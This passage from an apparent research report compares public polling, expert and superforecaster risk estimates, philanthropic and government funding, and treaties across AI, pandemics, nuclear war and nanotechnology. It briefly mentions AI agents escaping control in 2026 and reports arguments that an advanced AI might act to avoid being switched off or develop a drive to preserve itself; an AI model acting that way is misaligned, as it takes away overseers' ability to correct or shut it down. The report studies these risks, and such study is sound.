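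Journalists disagreed about the motives behind the companies' warnings. Kommersant's *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*, a Russian review of the world's press, quotes a columnist at *Der Spiegel* who would have dismissed such warnings as publicity six months earlier but now took them seriously. A columnist at *The Times* of London still saw warnings from rich technology executives as naked self-interest.

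### How large was the jump?

Concern probably rose less than news coverage did in September. Reuters/Ipsos had been asking since March whether AI was having a negative effect on society. In September 39% said it was, the highest share so far, but The Straits Times reports 36% for August, and the difference is no larger than the poll's margin of error. The question was also about the present, so a person could have become much more worried about the future without changing their answer.

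YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. Pew Research Center's question about AI in daily life shows almost the same rise among liberal Democrats, from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026, before the agents' escape became public. Although daily life and extinction are different subjects, the similarity suggests that much of the liberals' shift came before the summer's events.

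### A universal bias and a partisan split

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2024 and less worried in 2026. This reversal would be hard to explain if a bias common to all humans were the main influence on concern about AI. Such a bias should affect both parties in much the same way, and evolution would not have changed it in two years.

Politics is a more plausible explanation. Between Pew Research Center's 2024 and 2025 surveys, concern fell by five points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats, which nearly closed the gap between the parties. Donald Trump, who favours fast AI development, returned to the presidency between the two surveys. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, which Trump rejected because he wanted America to lead the AI race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI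 but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats considered the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

Kasperson and colleagues argued that when a risk becomes an issue in a campaign, people begin to interpret new information about it according to the side they are on. In Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology, balanced information similarly divided people by their values. Neither study shows that Trump's views changed anyone's mind about AI, and the timing alone can't prove it.

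Democrats may also have other reasons to dislike AI. The share who expect it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share barely changed. About two thirds of Democrats are highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about four in ten Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Clearer Thinking found that people who worry about one problem with AI tend to worry about the rest. Anger about jobs or electricity could therefore raise the number of people who say they are concerned about extinction.

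The split is only partial, because some politicians on the right also oppose fast development. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both appeared at a Washington forum on AI in September. In that month's Politico poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote, 17% on each side thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. People on the left were more likely than those on the right to say AI posed a "significant" risk (26% to 17%) and to support pausing development (58% to 44%).

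The shared 17% may reflect the bias, with politics affecting only people with weaker views. But people on both sides had also read the same warnings from the same researchers, which would produce the same agreement without any bias. The partisan changes do show that a universal fear of artificial minds does not explain most of the differences between Americans, or most of the change over time.

If a common tendency is at work, it may be a fear of losing control rather than a fear of other minds. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian retelling of a *New York Times* essay, treats AI as the latest in a series of panics that included climate change and COVID-19. It describes them as sharing a feeling of suddenly losing control. This feeling resembles dread in the psychometric paradigm, and a virus can provoke it as easily as a machine can. The essay interprets American culture but offers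 no measurements, so it can't settle the question.

### Did the concern last?

The AP-NORC research centre surveyed 2,140 American adults at the end of September, more than two weeks after Coxon's resignation. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. Similar shares of the two parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

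No pollster appears to have repeated any of September's questions between October and early December, so nobody knows yet whether the month was a peak or the start of a longer rise.

Downs's theory is a reason to watch how people react when they see what they would have to give up for a solution. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue. Respondents could support a pause without giving anything up. If an actual pause delayed new medicines, reduced the value of people's pensions or left China with the best models, some of its supporters would probably change their minds.

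## How do experts rank AI against pandemics, nuclear war and nanotechnology?

Experts on global catastrophes once considered nanotechnology about as dangerous as AI. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, asked participants at its conference on catastrophic risks how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, reports that the median estimate was a 5% chance each for AI and nanotechnology weapons wiping out humanity.

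Participants thought nanotechnology weapons were more likely than AI to kill at least a billion people (10% versus 5%). They put the chance of extinction from a nanotechnology accident, a category that would include grey goo, at only 0.5%. Like Drexler and Phoenix four years earlier, they apparently worried more about weapons than about accidents.

The survey was informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely on it. They excluded blank answers, although some people may have skipped a question because they thought the chance was zero. The AI question also covered only superintelligent AI, as a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes, so it left out the misuse of weaker systems.

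Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, gave his own estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which philosophers define more broadly than extinction, at 1 in 6 within a century. AI made up most of that risk, at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Nanotechnology no longer had a separate estimate.

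ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that Ord's total is close to the 19% that the 2008 participants gave for extinction from all causes. However, Ord and the survey's organisers were colleagues, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The evidence also differs greatly between hazards. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, so Ord could put the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. No comparable record exists for AI, so he had to rely on judgement. He meant his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. Some researchers, including the philosopher David Thorstad, think he was too pessimistic about engineered pandemics.

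### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve on such guesses with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill so that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

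Participants made forecasts, explained their reasoning in writing, discussed it in teams and revised their numbers over four stages. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which the organisers defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, which meant a population below 5,000. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they paid participants for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

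The table compares the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters with the two earlier sets. All figures are percentages, and those from the two surveys are medians. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's figures in a summary of its findings on AI.

| Hazard | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
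| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 5 | 10 | 0.38 | 2.13 |
| Nuclear war | 1 | 0.1 | 0.074 | 4 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | 3.3 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0018 | 1 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Nanotechnology accident | 0.5 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| All causes | 19 | 16.7 | 1 | 9.05 |

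AI ranks first or joint first in all three columns about extinction or existential catastrophe. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Judging by their medians, roughly one in six AI catastrophes of that size would end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes.

Estimates differ more on how the other hazards rank. Ord considered engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. The tournament's pandemic figures are also less reliable than its others, because participants estimated those risks only once, in a separate survey after the tournament. The institute's funders had worried that a long discussion of deadly pathogens might spread dangerous ideas.

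About 30 AI specialists answered, and they were far more worried than the superforecasters. Their median estimates were 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction. The nuclear specialists were also more worried about their own field, giving nuclear extinction a 0.55% chance, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In both fields, the specialists' extinction estimate was seven or eight times the superforecasters'. Specialists may know things that generalists don't, or people who already fear a hazard may be more likely to study it.

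Nanotechnology had once ranked level with AI as a danger, but in the 2022 tournament it came up mostly as something an AI might use. Some teams listed nanobots, along with bioweapons and nuclear weapons, among the ways an AI could kill people, and one team cited Drexler's grey goo.

When the organisers asked how to divide another $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, presumably because they thought fewer people were already working on AI.

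### Why nobody budged

Few participants changed their minds, although they argued for months and could win money by persuading each other. In the final forecasts, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

Most of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI specialists comes from what they think advanced AI would do once it existed, rather than whether it will arrive in time to do harm. The organisers tested this afterwards by asking participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from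 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it.

In their written explanations, sceptics argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to search. They also expected humans to fight back, and some argued that AI systems would have no ill intent. The more worried participants, like Bostrom, mostly didn't assume ill intent either, but suggested that an AI might act early to avoid being switched off, or use up resources that people need to survive.

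The participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 short-term indicators, so events in the next few years were unlikely to prove either side wrong. More discussion doesn't settle which kind of reasoning to trust either. Forecasters who trust long-run patterns will point out that predicted apocalypses keep failing to happen, while those who trust a detailed argument about AI will reply that nobody has built such a machine before.

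Some of the participants' reluctance to change their minds may be due to the comment-thread format rather than the subject. Participants who later commented on the announcement described hastily written notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. Fifty-one percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

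### How good were the forecasts?

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three other tests of AI, the experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%.

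The other results don't support the conclusion that the specialists are also right about the danger. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall, partly because the experts had been more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green technology. Neither group's individual forecasters did better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Participants with the best short-term records were as worried about long-term risks as those with the worst.

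The errors do matter for anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress in AI. A superforecaster who now expects AGI by 2070 should presumably raise their estimate towards the 1% that the group gave on that assumption. That 1% is several times the group's original figure but still far below the specialists' estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes again. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which asked for estimates under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

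| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | About 67% |

These experts consider AI more dangerous than nuclear war, pandemics and every other cause combined if AI progress is rapid, but less dangerous than those causes combined if it is slow. Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

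The ranking also depends on how experts classify catastrophes that involve AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share treated the other dangers as separate. Deaths from a virus designed with AI could count under AI or pandemics, so the two groups could agree about everything that was going to happen and still rank the hazards differently.

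### Five per cent and three per cent

Surveys of AI researchers have included many more people than the tournament did, though most cover only AI. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best known of these surveys, asking 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

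Critics say such questions introduce the idea they are meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part after reading the questions because he thought many assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others did the same, the survey would exaggerate how worried researchers are.

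Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She writes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to be campaigners. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the results as coming soon.

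That defence is weaker on what respondents meant by 5% than on who responded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The two versions also used different examples, which may explain part of the difference. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most people, and an institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. But nobody seems to have tested how much smaller, and some researchers may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

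A newer survey appears to contradict Grace's. In June and July 2024, researchers at University College London asked authors of AI papers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which included an answer to that question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and that public debate overstates their fear of extinction.

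Both results can be accurate, because the first survey measured how likely researchers think extinction is and the second measured how many name it as their main worry. For example, 100 researchers might all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and a 90% chance of flooding elections with lies. If 97 of them name the lies as their main worry and the other three name extinction, the first survey will record a median of 5% and the second will record 3% for existential risk. The same difference largely explains why more Americans express concern about extinction by AI than choose it from a list.

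Still, the numbers are somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, and it would be odd for someone who really believed in that chance to worry more about misinformation. Like most people, most researchers may not weigh their worries by expected loss, or many of them might not take their own 5% literally. Grace's question also included disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Probably all three explanations are true to some extent.

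The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately (4.0%), although one of its examples is a fear of using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares human interests. They also separated advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these four categories to the 3% gives 12%, which is a maximum because one answer could fall into several categories. That is slightly more than malicious use, but only about half of the nearly 25% who mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or careless use. AI researchers, like the public, worry more about how people use AI than about what AI might do on its own. One respondent did not fear a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but was afraid of how people use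 far less intelligent systems.

Specialists in AI risk have more varied worries than their reputation suggests. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked, from a list of 24, the three AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Even the top risk was picked only about twice as often as if the experts had chosen at random, which would have given each risk about 12.5%. Asking about only five years favours dangers that already exist.

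### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of opinion. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

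Bostrom predicts self-preservation in AI without assuming any human-like feelings, which answers a sceptic who could say that the second group is anthropomorphising. Many of Field's experts barely knew his argument, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in it, or had only heard the name. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

Field takes this as a reason to explain AI safety better. It may be, but people who find a subject far-fetched also don't read much about it, so scepticism could cause unfamiliarity as well as result from it. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Of the whole sample, 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

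### Are experts calmer than the public?

American voters seem to be more worried than AI experts about the gravest AI scenarios. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated 18 AI risks for likelihood and impact. Voters gave higher ratings on both. They considered existential scenarios, such as the collapse of civilisation, more likely than the experts did, and they also gave higher ratings to misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons.

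This could be because ordinary people are biased towards imagining enemies and experts have learned to correct for it, or because people who build AI have reasons to play down its dangers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention both possibilities and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The groups did agree that existential disasters were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but would be far more damaging if they happened.

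Different values seem to explain part of the gap between experts and the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public on 71 imagined developments, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI considering humans a threat. On the whole, experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good, so an expert and a member of the public could agree on how dangerous a system was but disagree about whether to welcome it.

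The newest comparison reverses the usual gap. In the 2026 panel, Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked for the chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public said 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, even though superforecasters had been very sceptical about extinction in 2022.

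A bad power grid failure could meet that definition, and experts expect AI to run a great deal of infrastructure. They mentioned errors in critical systems and cyberattacks most often, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. The public was less worried than the experts about a disaster of this size, which suggests that people aren't inclined to exaggerate every danger from AI. Perhaps members of the public picture either a chatbot that gives bad advice or the end of the world, and seldom think about the dangers in between.

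### Official assessments

Governments and international bodies have mostly avoided putting a probability on extinction. In the RAND assessment, Moon and colleagues compared the six hazards on other criteria, including how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence was. Their chapter on AI covers its effects on nuclear war and pandemics, damage to the environment, and the disempowerment of humanity. Leaving out probabilities avoids false precision, but an official dividing one budget among the six hazards would still have to decide which to prioritize.

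The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks risks by severity, based on ratings from more than 1,300 experts. Harmful outcomes of AI ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. AI also ranks higher over a longer horizon in AXA's polls of the public. The Forum's experts are mostly leaders in business, government and universities rather than specialists in AI, and they rated severity in general, so the ranking is weak evidence of their views on extinction.

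### Who counts as an expert?

The estimates depend heavily on whom the researchers invite and who bothers to answer. The response rates alone should make readers cautious.

| Survey | Who answered | Share of those invited | A main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors at six leading AI venues | 15% | Median chance of extinction or similar: 5% or 10% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4% | 3% most worried about existential risk |
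| Field | 111 researchers and engineers | 10% | 77% think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 120 authors at three leading conferences | 1.5% | Existential scenarios less likely than voters think |

The 4% for the London survey is lower than the 7.6% that O'Donovan and colleagues report because their figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire. A low response rate can allow bias in either direction, since worried people may be keener to answer and people like Dietterich may refuse, but it does not prove that a sample is biased.

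A survey's result can depend more on who was invited than on who declined to answer. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit on existential security gave a median 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. A reader pointed out in a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* that people who think advanced AI is far away rarely become leaders in AI safety, and that those who care mainly about present-day harms would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The 25% is a fair summary of what those leaders believe, but people who lead AI safety work are likely to think AI is dangerous in the first place.

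The Persuasion Tournament had a milder version of the same problem. About 42% of its experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good and have long treated AI as a leading danger. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two groups on AI. It may also explain part of the gap on other hazards, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war.

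Selection effects explain the size of the estimates much better than their order. Superforecasters had few ties to the movement, doubted that AI would advance quickly, and thought the specialists' estimates were far too high, but they still ranked AI above nuclear war and pandemics as a cause of human extinction.

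## Do money, research and law follow attention, and does AI crowd out other dangers?

Private donors who try to prevent catastrophes rank the dangers much as the specialists do. They give most to AI safety and least to nuclear risk, although nuclear war comes first in nearly every poll about extinction. Governments spend far more on infectious disease than on AI safety, mainly because disease kills people every year.

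### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the best like-for-like figures. Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest private donor to AI safety.

| Coefficient Giving's grants | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | On track for more than $1 billion |
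| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million so far |

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors, puts Coefficient Giving's AI grants for 2025 at about $400 million. That figure adds up public grants from two of the funder's funds, while Coefficient Giving's own total covers only technical research, security and efforts to build up the field. Across all the donors on the list, AI safety received about $550 million in 2025 and should receive about $1.8 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is partly guesswork. For example, it doubles the amount that one large adviser to donors moved in the first half of the year. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

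A smaller donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives an even larger share of its money to AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of its $34 million went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity.

Nuclear risk gets much less philanthropic money than AI risk. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has given the field about $180 million since 1983. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved nearly as much, $160 million, for a single new AI safety organisation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, estimated that philanthropists spent a total of about $47 million a year on nuclear security between 2014 and 2020.

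Carnegie and several other funders have since formed a two-year, $10.2 million consortium to revive the field, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the first round attracted nearly 500 applications. The consortium found more than $68 million in promising proposals and funded $5.4 million of them, or about 8%.

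The order is reversed for government spending. In early 2024, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* roughly estimated that the US government spent $24.3 billion on biosecurity in 2023, and that all governments together spent up to $100 billion a year. Foundations added about $1 billion, but only about 4% of that, or $40 million, came from donors focused on global catastrophes. The estimate counts influenza, drug-resistant bacteria and the response to COVID-19 as biosecurity. The author spent about 40 hours on it and thought the totals could be wrong by a factor of two or three, or about five after allowing for doubt about what counts as biosecurity.

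Public money for AI safety is small by comparison. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field through a table of 323 events, lists about $309 million over several years from five public funders in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. Its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful, because its comparison leaves out donors' annual totals. Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 alone exceed the $335 million the table records from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026.

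| Purpose | Philanthropy per year | Governments | What makes the figures hard to compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | About $550 million (2025) | About $309 million from five funders over several years | They leave out what AI companies spend on safety |
| All biosecurity | About $1 billion (early 2024) | $24.3 billion in the US (2023), up to $100 billion worldwide | Most of it goes to ordinary infectious disease |
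| Biosecurity for global catastrophes | About $40 million (early 2024) | Unknown | General work on vaccines also helps |
| Nuclear risk | About $47 million (2014–2020) | Perhaps $4 billion, a very rough guess | Diplomacy and military spending can both prevent war |

Even a single grant can be hard to classify. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety jumped to $43 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was one grant to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. People still disagree about whether the grant reduced or increased the danger.

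### Did attention come first?

For AI, private money came before public concern. Open Philanthropy's yearly spending on technical safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $82 million in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Coefficient Giving attributes its latest increase to faster progress in AI, the growing revenue of AI companies and an expected wave of new donors, and doesn't mention opinion polls. Governments acted later. Britain and the United States set up their safety institutes in 2023, just after concern about AI had jumped.

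Research doesn't always grow in step with grant funding. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted about 34 papers on how neural networks work internally in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but could trace only about $1 million in grants for this research. AI companies do much of it themselves, and the salaries they pay don't appear in a list of grants. In AI governance, by contrast, funding grew before publications did.

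Paper counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. Papers on training models with human ratings of their answers rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because the technique, which began as safety research, became a standard way to build chatbots. Nobody seems to have counted papers on AI, pandemics and nuclear war by the same rule, so publication counts can't show which hazard gets too little research.

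Staff numbers are easier to find but cover very different jobs. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, has a support unit of four people, up from three before 2022. Coefficient Giving alone has about 70 people working on AI safety, according to the funder bulletin. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, employs about 2,500. But the biological unit mostly organises meetings and collects reports, and thousands of other people work on disease in health ministries and laboratories.

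### What the law covers

The Biological Weapons Convention is the oldest of these laws and has the most members, but it has some of the weakest means of enforcement. It took effect in 1975 and binds 189 states, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, it has no international organisation to carry it out. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories and outbreaks. A record 113 did so for 2024, but nobody inspects the laboratories to check the reports.

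A working group has been trying to fix this since 2023. By August 2026 delegates had settled or nearly settled 93.5% of the text, with five working days left in December for the rest, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, said it had broken a 21-year deadlock, but warned that years of work might be wasted if the talks failed.

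COVID-19 led to a new treaty, though slowly. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that in May 2026 they agreed they needed more time. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives the new deadline as May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began. Older health regulations already require countries to report outbreaks.

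AI regulation has moved faster in Europe. The EU AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control and help with biological weapons. Companies that break the rules face fines. Most of the Act concerns more ordinary harms, such as unfair decisions about jobs and credit, and it exempts military AI.

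Outside Europe, governments have mostly relied on promises. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced.

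| Hazard | Main instrument | Position in early December 2026 | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | In force, 189 states | No inspectors |
| Pandemics | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Adopted but not open for signature | None yet |
| Nanomaterials | EU and US chemicals rules | In force | National regulators |
| AI | EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Fines |
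| AI | Paris Call | Signed by six countries and ten companies | Unclear |

Public fear explains little of this table. Few people worry about nanomaterials, but existing chemicals laws cover them. A treaty is much harder to get, however frightened voters are, because rival states have to agree to it.

### Spending per point of risk

One way to compare how neglected different dangers are is to divide yearly spending on each by its estimated probability of disaster. The danger with less spending per percentage point looks more neglected.

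This calculation uses Coefficient Giving's figures for 2025 because they come from one funder in one year. The probabilities come from Ord (10% for AI and about 3% for engineered pandemics) and from the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, who put extinction at 0.38% for AI and 0.01% for engineered pandemics, and a catastrophe at 2.13% and 0.8%, respectively.

| Estimate used | AI: dollars per percentage point | Engineered pandemics: dollars per percentage point | Looks more neglected |
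| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | $35 million | $22 million | Engineered pandemics |
| Superforecasters, extinction | $924 million | $6.5 billion | AI |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | $165 million | $81 million | Engineered pandemics |

Coefficient Giving spent 5.4 times as much on AI as on biosecurity, so engineered pandemics look more neglected unless AI is more than 5.4 times as likely to cause the disaster in question. Ord thought AI was about three times as likely, which makes pandemics look more neglected. The superforecasters thought AI was 38 times as likely to cause extinction, which makes AI look more neglected, but less than three times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity, which makes pandemics look more neglected for that outcome.

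The middle row depends on the superforecasters' 0.01% estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic. If they had put it at 0.1%, engineered pandemics would have looked more neglected in all three rows. Few people can reliably tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance for an event they have never seen happen.

The result depends even more on what counts as spending. Replacing Coefficient Giving's $65 million with the US government's $24.3 billion raises the figure for pandemics to $8.1 billion per point on Ord's estimates, which makes AI look far more neglected in every row. That exaggerates in the other direction, because much of the government's money would do little against a pathogen designed to defeat vaccines. The fair figure lies somewhere between the two, and the range is wide enough that someone could defend either verdict.

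### What the next dollar buys

More seriously, money per point of risk ignores what the money achieves. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley start from the effect of the spending instead, using the same cost-benefit method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. Their argument doesn't rely on the value of future generations, so it avoids one of the main disputes about extinction.

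They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of about 1.85% over ten years. They then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

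1. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for preventing one death is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit comes later than the cost, so they discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

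The package therefore passes the test even with cautious assumptions at nearly every step. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a middling value for each life and a lower discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost.

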